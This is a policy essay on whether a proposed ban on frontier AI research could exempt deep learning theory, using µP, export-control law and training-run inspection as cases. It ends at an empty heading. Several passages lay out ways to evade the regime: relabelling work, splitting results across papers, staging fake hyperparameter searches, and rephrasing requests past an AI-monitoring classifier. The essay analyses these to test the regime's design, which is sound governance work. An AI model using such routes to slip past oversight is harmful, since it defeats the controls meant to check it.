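Much of the research on µP, like Pasteur's, seeks both understanding and practical use. Yang and Hu wanted to explain feature learning, partly because of its practical value. Later, to reduce the compute needed for tuning, they and their colleagues had to explain why the best settings change with a network's width. An official applying the words "primarily" and "principally" must rank these two aims, and there may be no fact that settles the ranking. A theorist can honestly emphasize usefulness when applying to a company for funding and understanding when applying for an exemption.

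A supporter of the aim criterion could reply that courts judge people's purposes all the time, using evidence such as funding, contracts and internal plans. An aim also exists before the work begins, when no one can yet know the effects. These advantages would help officials deal with a company team whose managers had ordered it to halve training costs. But an aim is weak evidence of what a piece of theory will make possible, so they would not have helped with Yang and Hu's 2020 paper, which had a mostly explanatory aim and still produced a recipe.

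### The Dutch dispute over bird flu research

Scientists and a government have already fought in court over where basic research ends. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air. His team had produced a form of the virus that spread this way between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble human ones. The team wanted to publish the details in *Science*, an American journal.

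The controversy in the United States surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export licence as the only instrument available, according to slides on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). EU rules required a licence to send technology for making certain dangerous viruses outside the Union, and sending a manuscript to an American journal could count as an export. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) that the health minister told parliament on 7 March 2012 that Fouchier needed a permit to share the detailed information outside the EU.

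Fouchier replied that his work was basic science and therefore exempt. He regarded the demand as censorship and feared that applying would set a precedent, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). He considered submitting the paper without permission, which carried a possible penalty of six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest on 24 April. Three days later, in a letter filed under the Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the responsible state secretary told parliament that he had decided to grant the licence. *Science* published the paper that June.

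The medical centre then went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need export licences to publish. The government argued that the manuscript described how to make the virus more contagious, and so came under the rules on weapons technology. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland agreed with the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* gives three of its reasons. The court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", so the research went beyond basic science. It also held that it had to read exceptions strictly, or the regulations would lose their force, and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research.

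The two sides were describing the same experiments. Fouchier's team could say it wanted to know whether H5N1 could spread through the air, and which genetic changes would allow it. To find out, the team had to make a virus that did so, and the court treated this step as the goal. Deep learning theorists often work the same way. A theorist may explain why the best learning rate shifts with width by constructing a network in which it does not shift. On the Dutch court's reasoning, constructing that network could count as a practical goal, and even Yang and Hu's 2020 paper might lose its exemption.

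The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015, on 22 June according to UNODA and on 15 July according to Arms Control Law. It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, which left nothing to decide. It did not find that his work was basic research. The 2013 judgment is therefore evidence of how a court might read the exemption, but it has no force as a precedent. Scientists who comply with a licence requirement may also lose the chance to challenge it, while those who refuse risk prosecution.

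### Definitions based on publication

American export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, define fundamental research by whether researchers openly share their results, not by their aims. Under section 734.8, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the rules do not apply to technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The section defines fundamental research as "research in science, engineering, or mathematics" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The definition dates from June 2016, and BIS lists a version last updated in January 2025 as the current regulation.

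A µP paper written for open publication meets this test easily. It is research in mathematics and engineering, and machine-learning researchers ordinarily publish such results. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that research intended for publication counts as fundamental even if no journal accepts it, and that published information is outside the rules in any case. The effect on training is irrelevant to the test, so the paper would pass however much computation µP saved developers.

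Research still under way is exempt from the export rules only if the researchers are free to publish it. A sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without affecting the exemption. But if a company decides to keep a result secret, as Meta did with MetaP, the result can fall under the rules. A secret method could therefore be covered while a published one with much the same mathematics and effect on training is exempt, even though every developer in the world can use the published one.

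That outcome makes sense for export controls, which are meant to stop particular foreign countries from getting technology that the United States has and they lack. Once a method is public, requiring a licence achieves little. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues instead want assurance that no country, including the United States and China, is advancing AI capabilities, so for them publishing a dangerous method increases the danger.

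A publication test would also be circular in a research ban. The MIRI draft forbids publishing banned research, so a theorist would need to know whether the ban applied before relying on an intention to publish. Drafters could avoid this by exempting all published work except work on listed subjects. The American rules do something similar, since the BIS guidance excludes encryption code from the exemption for published work.

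The American approach goes back to NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued on 21 September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization". Because the definition includes applied research, it is much broader than Wassenaar's. *Tensor Programs V* would fit it even if an official judged the whole paper to be applied.

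The directive followed a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, which found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. Reagan's policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies would classify the research, and they would decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Researchers therefore know in advance whether their work is restricted, but officials have to foresee where a project will lead. An official reading a proposal on feature learning in infinitely wide networks, for example, would probably have seen no reason to classify it.

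NSDD-189 would protect µP less than its definition suggests. It applies to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, but Yang and his colleagues worked mainly at Microsoft and OpenAI. It also allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon after the directive was issued that a careful reading of it and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. Such a directive cannot override a law, so NSDD-189 would not protect theorists if Congress passed a research ban.

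### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and its research exemptions depend mostly on whether these have been released and for what purpose. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, including their output, that are specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are placed on the market or put into service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

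In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, replacing paragraphs 2 and 7 of the article and adding a paragraph 13, but it left both research exemptions unchanged. In the preamble, the EU limits paragraph 6 by explaining that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if researchers use it. For example, a chatbot on general sale does not become exempt when a physicist uses it for research.

Paragraph 8 would exempt all work on µP up to the release of a model, whether the researchers wanted to understand networks or to outdo their competitors. This suits a law about products, since a model that nobody uses cannot harm customers. In a ban on superintelligence, the same clause would exempt most of what the drafters want to stop. A company could design and train the most capable system in the world as a development activity, and the exemption would end only when the company released the system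 or, arguably, began using it internally.

Paragraph 6 is a more promising model for a narrow exemption covering the small networks that many theorists train, measure and never use again. Such a clause would let these experiments continue without treating each network as a product, but it would not settle what the theorists may do with the results. The test networks behind µP could have stayed in the laboratory, and the scaling rule would still have been useful to anyone training a large model.

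### Restricting a whole subject

Unlike all these exemptions, the US Atomic Energy Act restricts data on certain subjects by default. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of whether the person who produced the data works for the government, wanted to understand nature or planned to publish. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, read literally, the law restricts it from the moment someone thinks of it.

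The table compares how these rules would treat µP as Yang and colleagues published it with how they would treat it if a company had kept it secret. Where a rule does not cover AI training methods, the entry shows what would happen if a ban used the same wording.

| Rule | What it depends on | Published µP | Secret version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of basic research | Expected use of the results | Doubtful | Not basic |
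| Wassenaar exemptions | Main aim, or availability to the public | Exempt once public | Not exempt |
| US export rules | Freedom and intention to publish | Exempt | Not exempt |
| EU AI Act, paragraph 6 | Sole purpose of the system | Test networks exempt | Commercial model not exempt |
| EU AI Act, paragraph 8 | Whether the system is on the market or in service | Exempt | Exempt until then |
| Atomic Energy Act | Subject | Restricted | Restricted |

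A subject rule avoids the argument over motives that occupied the Dutch court, and it treats the published and secret versions alike, as a ban on cheaper training would have to. But the subject is hard to choose. A law on "all data concerning the training of neural networks" would cover nearly all of deep learning theory, including generalisation bounds that no engineer uses. A narrower law on data about choosing hyperparameters for general-purpose models would cover *Tensor Programs V* but probably miss the work on the neural tangent kernel that led to it. Nuclear officials faced a similar problem because the Act covers civil reactors as well as bombs. They restricted everything, then declassified large amounts of reactor data. The AI Technique Whitelist in the MIRI draft would work similarly for training runs in the monitored band.

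The courts have never settled whether the American government can enforce such a rule against private citizens who work something out for themselves. The best-known attempt came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article nonetheless contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish it. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

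The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed much of the same information in a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court has decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, so an American ban on publishing theory would face the same challenge.

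The order kept the article out of print for about six months. It could not stop someone else from reaching similar conclusions, even though the subject was one of the most closely guarded in the world and Morland had to tour factories to understand it. The central argument for µP needs only a page of algebra about how sums grow, so any theorist curious about wide networks could rederive it.

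## Tests for telling understanding from engineering

A theory exemption would need a test that officials could apply to a particular paper or research plan. Existing legal definitions do not supply one, because none of them depends on how much a result would reduce the cost of training. A poor test might restrict research that no developer would use. It might also exempt research that the drafters wanted to stop, especially if researchers described restricted work in terms that put it in a permitted category (relabelling).

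### Six tests and six papers

Drafters could choose from at least six tests:

- Aim: exempt research whose main purpose is to explain or predict how networks learn, and restrict research whose main purpose is to improve how people train them.
- Form: exempt theorems and explanations, and restrict procedures, meaning instructions or software that someone could follow to train a network.
- Expected effect: restrict research that officials expect to raise capability or cut computation by a large amount. The MIRI draft takes this approach.
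- Measured saving: restrict a result if, in a standard experiment, it lets a network reach the same loss with at least 10% less computation than a reference method needs.
- Distance from use: count the further steps (derivations, experiments or programs missing from the paper) that a developer would need before using the result to train a large language model, and restrict it if there are two or fewer.
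- Generality: restrict a result if it works about as well on tasks from other fields as on the task it came from.

The 10% and the two steps are arbitrary figures that make the tests definite enough to try out.

Five papers from the history of µP are useful cases. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described the neural tangent kernel in 2018. In 2020 Yang and Hu defined µP as part of a classification of scaling rules, in the fourth Tensor Programs paper. *Tensor Programs V* turned µP into a method for tuning large models. In 2025 Hayou proved, in a simplified case, that learning rates transfer. In 2026 Kalra and Barkeshli traced most of µP's benefit to the learning rate of the embedding layer.

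The remaining case is a 2025 position paper that proposes singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, as a basis for alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. The theory concerns the shape of the loss around its lowest points. In a network with a single weight w, a loss of w² stays below 0.0001 only when w is within 0.01 of its best value, while a loss of w⁴ stays below 0.0001 when w is within 0.1. When two low points fit the data equally well, Bayesian methods favour the flatter one because more of the weights around it give a low loss. Proponents hope to use these shapes to work out what a network has learned and how its training data led it there.

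The table gives each test's result, based on what officials could have known when the paper came out. "Unclear" means they could have defended either answer.

| Paper | Aim | Form | Expected effect | Measured saving | Distance from use | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel, 2018 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted |
| Definition of µP, 2020 | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted |
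| µP as a tuning method, 2022 | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted | Restricted |
| Proof of transfer, 2025 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Restricted |
| Embedding learning rates, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Exempt | Unclear | Restricted | Restricted |
| Singular learning theory for alignment, 2025 | Unclear | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted |

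Three of the tests (aim, expected effect and distance from use) clearly exempt the 2020 paper and restrict the 2022 one. Many people would probably want that result, but it is awkward to defend, because the earlier paper already contains the rule that the later one applies.

### The researchers' aim

The aim test works well in the clearest cases. Jacot and his colleagues wanted to understand training, and so did Yang and Hu. *Tensor Programs V* is written for practitioners and empirical researchers, and promises them faster tuning and better use of their hardware.

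A researcher's aim would be difficult to test because officials would learn it mainly from the researcher. In *The Idea of ‘Basic Research’ in Language and Practice*, Calvert (2004) identified six definitions of basic research in interviews with British and American scientists and policy-makers. Her 2006 paper drew on conversations with 49 researchers and policy-makers in the two countries. According to Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*, she concluded that the term has "a flexible repertoire of characteristics" that people draw on selectively to protect their interests and scientific ideals. The article also complains that scientists asked whether their work could benefit a business will demur on the grounds that it is pure research.

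Other sociologists have found that working scientists generally understand the distinction between basic and applied science and consider it relevant, so the distinction has some meaning. But it is flexible enough that people can use it to their advantage, and they would have a much stronger reason to do so under a ban with criminal penalties than in an argument over funding.

*Tensor Programs V* could easily have presented the same experiments as a test of a prediction from infinite-width theory, that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as networks widen. This is a scientific question, and Hayou later answered it for simplified networks. But the plots would have been identical, and an engineer could still have read the settings off them.

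Kalra and Barkeshli's study would be hard to classify even if everyone involved were candid about its purpose. It seeks to understand why µP works better than theory can explain. It also develops three measures for comparing ways of transferring hyperparameters: how well a formula predicts the loss, whether errors in the learning rate matter more or less as networks widen, and how much final performance a method loses. All three would be useful to a developer choosing a method. Barkeshli is affiliated with both the University of Maryland and Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so an official could cite the research question as evidence that the study aims at understanding, or the Meta affiliation as evidence that it aims at engineering.

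The test could also wrongly restrict safety research. Proponents of singular learning theory want to control what networks learn by choosing the training data, which is a practical aim. Drafters could add safety to the list of permitted aims, but anyone working on training data could claim that aim. The same proponents write that developers now use essentially the same methods to align models as to make them more capable, and that the main difference is the data they choose.

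### Theorems that contain recipes

The form of a research output is easier to check than its aim, because an inspector only has to look at the output. Software is the easiest form to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that AI systems could screen the code of high-risk organisations and report, for example, that a program implements a novel training algorithm. Such a system might well have flagged the software package released with *Tensor Programs V*.

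Mathematical papers are harder to judge by their form. Yang and Hu's 2020 paper and *Tensor Programs V* each contain a numbered three-step algorithm. The 2020 algorithm calculates an infinitely wide network's behaviour with the Tensor Programs technique, but it is of little use to engineers. Even when the function φ is as simple as squaring, the number of terms in the calculation grows at least in proportion to 2^t, where t is the number of training steps. Twenty steps produce about a million terms, and real training runs have many thousands of steps.

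The algorithm in *Tensor Programs V* is the tuning method itself. A strict form test would restrict both that algorithm and the harmless one in the 2020 paper. But the 2020 paper presents µP as a definition, a short list of exponents, followed by a theorem that no other stable rule lets every layer learn as much. Officials who went by form could therefore have removed the harmless algorithm from that paper and left in µP, the rule that engineers went on to use.

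Rewording an engineering procedure as a mathematical statement takes almost no effort. For example, "Divide the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width" can become "If the hidden layers have width n and learning rate η/n, each training step changes the hidden values by an amount that does not depend on n." An engineer learns the same thing from either sentence.

Some theorems supply a setting directly. Hayou gives a formula for the best learning rate for a single step on m training examples, in a very wide network with D hidden layers and no function φ:

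best rate = (m ÷ D) × (y · Ky) ÷ (Ky · Ky)

Here y is the list of correct answers, and K is a table of how similar the training inputs are to one another. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A program could calculate this rate from the data without a search. The formula has no practical value because it covers one step in a network that nobody would deploy. But a comparable theorem about whole training runs of transformers would be a tuning method.

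Drafters could close this gap by restricting every theorem from which someone could read off a training setting. This would restrict the 2020 paper and Hayou's proof, along with much of optimisation theory, where theorems often assume a particular range of learning rates.

### Expected effects and measured savings

The expected-effect test at least addresses the reason for the ban, since the MIRI drafters are worried about what research will make possible, not about the procedures themselves. But it requires officials to make forecasts, and their main source of information would be researchers, who tend to promise a lot under present incentives. *Tensor Programs V* advertised a "massive speedup," and an official who believed that claim would have restricted the paper.

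Under a ban, the same authors would have a strong incentive to describe the method as a modest convenience for small networks. The test would then allow undersold results and restrict those whose authors were boastful or merely hopeful. *Tensor Programs V* may have claimed too much for µP, since a fitted curve did slightly better in the January 2026 comparison. Officials who suppressed the paper might have kept developers from a gain that was available by other means.

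Scher and colleagues compare the division that would make these judgements to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that decides day to day what counts as a nuclear secret. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear officials can start from a document's subject, while officials applying Article VIII would also have to predict what a result will lead to.

Measuring the saving replaces the forecast with an experiment, but the result depends on the method chosen for comparison. Researchers who wanted an exemption would choose the most favourable one. In the earlier worked example, transfer saves 89% of the total computation compared with ten full-size trials, but only 11% compared with a fitted curve, which is just over the threshold. It saves nothing compared with reusing an earlier model's settings, unless the new settings are better. In the translation experiment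 in *Tensor Programs V*, transfer did no better than the software's default settings.

Another problem is that some innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose a method's advantage grew as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in computation. If it saved only 5% of the computation in a run of 10^18 FLOP, it would be exempt, but at 10^22 FLOP it would cut the required computation about thirty-five-fold. The test could also restrict ideas that are useless to frontier developers. This error is at least as likely because, as Scher notes, practitioners report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly.

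Officials could insist on larger experiments, but then they would have to develop the idea themselves. Measuring what the 2020 paper would save required working out a version for transformers, choosing settings to tune and comparing the results with a conventional search. That is most of the work in *Tensor Programs V*, so a government laboratory that applied the test thoroughly would have to develop the tuning method before it could decide whether to ban it.

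Researchers could also divide a large gain among several papers, each of which fell below the threshold.

### Distance from use

Counting the remaining steps comes closest to what people usually mean by the difference between theory and engineering. After reading *Tensor Programs V*, a developer could install the package and begin tuning. Training a language model with only the 2020 paper would have taken at least three further steps: showing that the best learning rate stays the same as width grows, deriving the rule for Adam, and adapting and testing it on transformers. Starting from the neural tangent kernel would have taken even more steps, because someone first had to notice that the theory left out feature learning and then find a scaling rule that restored it.

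The number of steps depends on who is using the result and for what. The 2020 paper gives the complete rule for plain gradient descent, so a developer training a simple image classifier that way needed only to check that the best learning rate stayed the same. Steps also vary much in difficulty. Deriving the rule for Adam takes a few lines of algebra once someone thinks to do it. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Three steps that took human researchers about a year might then take days, so a threshold set today would exempt results that were almost ready to use.

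Researchers could defeat the test by stopping early. One group could publish a scaling theorem for Adam and another some measurements on small networks, each several steps from a usable method. A developer with both papers would be much closer to one. Something like this happened without any attempt at evasion in 2023, when *Tensor Programs IVb* extended the classification of scaling rules to Adam as a work of theory. If a ban had suppressed the 2022 paper, the rule for Adam could have come out a year later as a theorem.

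The test would also restrict papers that repeat a recipe published elsewhere. Hayou has to define µP before proving anything, so the paper states how the initial weights of the hidden and output layers shrink with width and how the learning rate changes under Adam. Kalra and Barkeshli include a table of µP's settings for every part of a transformer and a full derivation for both gradient descent and Adam. If µP were banned, officials would have to restrict these papers too or let them republish the method. Officials could exempt a paper's new results and require the author to delete the background, but readers who cannot learn what µP is would not understand a proof about it.

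### Results that carry over to other tasks

Article VIII exempts research on specific applications if it does not advance general capabilities, so the MIRI draft already uses generality to some extent. In an online discussion of the draft, a commenter tried to make that boundary more precise. The commenter was looking for a category that is politically viable and covers most or all research towards artificial general intelligence, and thought it acceptable, though sad, if the category also took in some other work. The suggestions, which the commenter called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones, included these:

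- Researchers must declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. A task as broad as predicting text would not count.
- They must show that the system depends on knowledge of its field, by removing that knowledge and demonstrating that the system stops working.
- If other researchers can copy the system into another field and it works well there, it is banned.
- Researchers must explain why the work is promising, and the reasons must be specific to the field.

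The commenter also worried that the committee applying any such rule would face strong pressure to allow more research, and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. One of the drafters replied that they had no good answers yet on the details of Article VIII and expected to work on the question. Scher's June 2026 paper covers how to verify research restrictions and explicitly leaves aside which research to restrict.

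The copying rule is the hardest of these suggestions to evade. A theorist could relabel a paper on µP as a study of learning rates for X-ray classifiers, run every experiment on X-rays and declare medical diagnosis as the task. The paper would then satisfy a rule based on declarations, and perhaps the draft's exemption for applications, but it would fail the copying rule as soon as someone tried the same scaling on a language model. The rule therefore depends on someone running that test, and in a country that obeyed the ban, inspectors would be the most likely to do it.

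The rule is far too broad for theory. The commenter had systems in mind, and a system for predicting protein interactions can contain knowledge of proteins that makes it useless for other tasks. Theorems about networks rarely contain such subject-specific knowledge, so even a generalisation bound that no engineer has ever used would fail the test. The rule would restrict a theorem for being a good one, which is why the last column of the table is the same for every paper.

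Drafters could combine two tests, restricting a paper only if officials expect a large effect and the result is within two steps of use. This combination would restrict *Tensor Programs V* and exempt the other five papers, which looks sensible. But researchers could then escape the ban by either underselling a result or stopping a step early. If drafters instead restricted any paper that met either condition, they would also restrict the embedding study, and the status of Hayou's proof and the singular learning theory paper would be in doubt.

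### Allowing the definition and banning the method

If officials had exempted the 2020 paper and banned *Tensor Programs V*, the public would have had the scaling rule for gradient descent but not the version for Adam, the evidence that tuned settings carry over to transformers, the advice about which settings do not transfer, or the software.

Most of this was within reach of other researchers. Yang and Hu had already trained networks of several widths on a standard set of small images and plotted accuracy against learning rate. They used the plot to check a prediction about the largest learning rate a network can tolerate. In the conventional setup this maximum shrank in proportion to 1/width, and under µP it stayed constant. They focused on where each curve ended, but a reader could also have looked at where it peaked, which is the best learning rate. Hayou credits the 2020 paper with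 showing by experiment that learning rates transfer, although *Tensor Programs V* presents the transfer of settings as its own contribution. If a specialist can place the discovery in the earlier paper, officials could hardly have relied on a clear division between the two.

The evidence from transformers would have been the most valuable thing to withhold. With only the 2020 paper, a developer would have risked an expensive run on a theorem about simpler networks and a different optimizer. After *Tensor Programs V*, the developer could point to a successful run with 6.7 billion weights. But other groups could have gathered similar evidence, enough to show that the idea was promising, from experiments well below the monitoring threshold. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more than about 10^21 FLOP to develop, and knows of no method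 that could reliably find every group of chips large enough for such work.

The best justification for banning only the later paper is therefore that the ban would have delayed developers. They would have had to notice the tuning use themselves, rederive the rule for Adam and test it in secret, and many would not have bothered. This could help a government trying to slow progress, but officials who defended the ban this way would have to admit that the central idea was public.

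They could have tried to protect the idea by cutting the definition of µP out of the 2020 paper. The classification would have given it away. Yang and Hu's formula says how fast the changes in each layer shrink or grow with width, and a layer learns at every width when the result is zero. For the hidden layers, with c and a both set to zero, the condition is

min(a′ + b′, 2a′) = 1

where a′ and b′ are the exponents of the output layer. Setting both to ½ satisfies it. For the input layer the condition is then 2a + 1 = 0, so a is −½. Together with the usual size for the initial values, these are the exponents of µP. A student could do the calculation in a few minutes, so officials would have had to remove the formula as well, and with it the paper's account of why conventional scaling fails to learn features in very wide networks.

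Officials who wanted to keep µP secret would have had to ban the whole 2020 paper, and to recognize that year that a ban was needed.

### Judging effects in advance

The 2020 paper gave little sign of that need, and its conclusion doesn't mention tuning. Yang and Hu expected their technique to open up the theory of reinforcement learning, of self-supervised learning (in which a network learns from data without human labels) and of networks that generate images or text. An official who believed them would have classified the paper as basic science. The value of µP for tuning large models became clear only with the experiments in *Tensor Programs V*, about a year after the rule was made public. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how much µP saves compared with simpler methods.

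Scher suggests that high-risk organisations and researchers could register their plans with the authorities before starting work. Screening the plans would mainly prevent people from doing restricted research by accident. It would also make violations harder to excuse, because a researcher who had done restricted work would either have been misclassified by the authorities or have got around the register. But Scher concedes that "predicting downstream effects of research is inherently difficult", as µP illustrates. Any competent official could have seen the practical use of a plan for *Tensor Programs V*, which would have proposed tuning large models by experimenting on small ones. The use would have been harder to see in a plan for the 2020 paper, which would have proposed classifying the infinite-width limits of neural networks by whether they learn features.

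Reviewing papers before publication would give officials more information. They would have had the definition of µP and the plot of learning rates. But to object, a reviewer would have had to notice a use that the conclusion does not mention, in a long and technical paper, while reading many others that led to nothing. The few people who could do this are mostly theorists in the same field. A reviewer who did notice the use would also have discovered the restricted idea, and would presumably have to report it as an inadvertent discovery.

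Officials can still make rough judgements about whole topics. Even without foreseeing µP, they could have known that research on how learning rates should change with model size is more likely to help developers than research on generalisation bounds. The MIRI draft's category of controlled research would suit such cases. Research Controls could have placed the study of scaling rules there in 2020 and followed it as the tuning method took shape. When the experiments succeeded, the division could have moved the topic into the banned category and stopped *Tensor Programs V* from appearing, but anyone who had downloaded the 2020 paper would already have had the rule.

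## Whether inspecting training runs could replace a ban on theory

If officials cannot tell in advance which theory will prove useful, they could let theorists work and publish freely but prevent developers from using new results in training. Officials would then examine a particular training run, with access to its code and data, instead of guessing what a paper might lead to. The MIRI draft already contains most of the provisions this would need, although they were intended to support a research ban.

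### How inspectors would review a run

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and check its code against the AI Technique Whitelist. To catch a developer who submitted one program and ran another, they could rerun the declared job and compare the results. The Technical Body could propose additions to the whitelist, but the United States or China could veto them, so years might pass after a theorist published a discovery before any developer could lawfully use it in a large run.

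Scher lists 28 ways to verify research restrictions. Most of them, such as rewards for whistleblowers and the monitoring of chip factories, would work the same whether or not theory was exempt. The most useful one for this design is reviewing training code for new methods. Scher expects that someone breaking the rules would develop a method on a small secret cluster and then want a large cluster to exploit it. Large clusters would be monitored, so inspectors, or a program that reported only violations, could check that every algorithm in a training run was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. If theorists could publish freely, officials would have to define "known" by a fixed date, because otherwise each new result would pass the test as soon as it appeared.

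Two other mechanisms, registering research plans and reviewing papers before publication, regulate researchers. Applying them to theorists would bring back the restrictions this design is supposed to avoid. Officials could get some of the same information by reading what theorists publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already reads the scientific literature in its field for this purpose.

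Scher also suggests monitoring what people ask AI systems to do. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would read users' requests and the systems' outputs and flag restricted research. If theory were exempt, officials would be relying on the classifier to distinguish understanding from engineering. It would have to allow a request to prove that the best learning rate converges as networks widen, but block a request to work out the best learning rate for a large language model. Users could easily phrase the second request as the first. Scher adds that this kind of monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant chips, because running a model takes relatively few of them.

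### What an inspector would see of µP

µP itself would cause little trouble. It has been public since 2020, so the Technical Body could put it on the whitelist and let developers use it under the cap. A similar rule that a theorist published after the agreement took effect would be harder to deal with.

Inspectors could easily recognise some new results. Muon, for example, adds several matrix multiplications to every training step, and an inspector who knew the standard optimizers would notice them. Other results would be harder to recognise because they appear in a training run only as numbers.

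| Result | What the submitted run would contain | Could inspectors recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new optimizer such as Muon | New operations in the code | Yes |
| A scaling rule such as µP | Particular learning rates and initial weights | Only if the code covers several widths |
| A new way to split computation between size and data | A number of weights and a number of tokens | They would see the numbers but not the reason for them |
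| A better data filter | The filtered text | With difficulty |

The GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V* shows how little an inspector would find. After 467 trials, the researchers chose a learning rate of 0.006, multiplied the initial weights by 2.5 and the embedding layer's output by 10, and left the other multipliers tested at 1. If the small network's width of 256 is the base, the rules for Adam keep the embedding layer's learning rate at 0.006 in a network of width 4,096 and lower the hidden layers' rate to 0.000375. A developer could work this out on paper and type the results into a configuration file. Since µP and the conventional setup can be made identical at any single width, nothing else in the program would show that the developer had used these rules.

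Inspecting a training run would not show how the developer chose its hyperparameters, because the run would be the same whether the developer used a theory, searched at random or was lucky. The GPT-3 search sampled learning rates at random between 0.0001 and 0.1, so an ordinary search over that range could have found a similar value. The Technical Body could demand records of the search, but the trials would be too small to need approval, so inspectors would have no records of their own to compare them with. A developer who already knew which values to use could stage a search around them.

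Inspectors would do better with a program that could build the network at several widths. *Tensor Programs V* recommends a test called coordinate checking for finding mistakes in µP code. The engineer trains networks of different widths for a few steps and measures whether the values inside them change by about the same amount, as they should under µP. An inspector could use the same test to detect an unlisted scaling rule, but not if the developer submitted only fixed numbers for one width, because the test compares networks of different widths.

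The finished model might show signs of a violation. Scher proposes testing models for unexplained capability gains. A model with 6.7 billion weights that performed like one with 13 billion would attract attention. But better data could also produce such a gain, and researchers still cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of a violation.

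### Fixing the permitted settings

The Technical Body could try to close this gap by listing permitted settings as well as permitted methods. The MIRI draft's definition of training methods names architectures, optimizers, data selection and several other items, but not learning rates or initial weights. To cover those, officials would need to amend the definition or read its catch-all phrase, "other training methods", broadly.

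It would not work for officials to fix only the learning rate, because a developer could get the effect of a forbidden rate by changing a layer's multiplier and initial weights. Officials would have to fix those for every layer too.

Officials would also need values for every permitted size of network. A single conventional learning rate would not work for all of them, because the best rate changes with width. If officials let the settings vary with width, they would have to choose a formula, which is a parametrization. They would therefore need the theory to write a sensible list, even though they were trying to keep its newer results out of training.

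The GPT-3 experiment gives a rough idea of how much performance developers would give up by keeping old settings. The retrained model reached a loss of 2.03 on text held back from training with the original settings, and 1.98 with the transferred ones. Differences in attention and number format may account for some of the gap. The drafters of a ban would not mind if the same computation produced a less capable model, but permitted uses would suffer too. A medical model, for example, would need more chips to reach the same accuracy.

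Fixed settings would also suit some networks much better than others. *Tensor Programs V* reports another experiment, in which a translation network with 211 million weights scored 26.40 with the software's default settings and 26.34 in the median search with µP. The defaults worked well because someone had already tuned them for that design. When the researchers tuned the same network directly, trying three combinations of settings in each search, two of their three searches ended in divergence. A developer with an unusual design and no well-tested defaults could lose a whole run to settings that officials had chosen for a different design. Officials could allow a range of values instead, but a range wide enough for unusual networks would probably include the best settings for ordinary ones.

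### How much of the research would be visible

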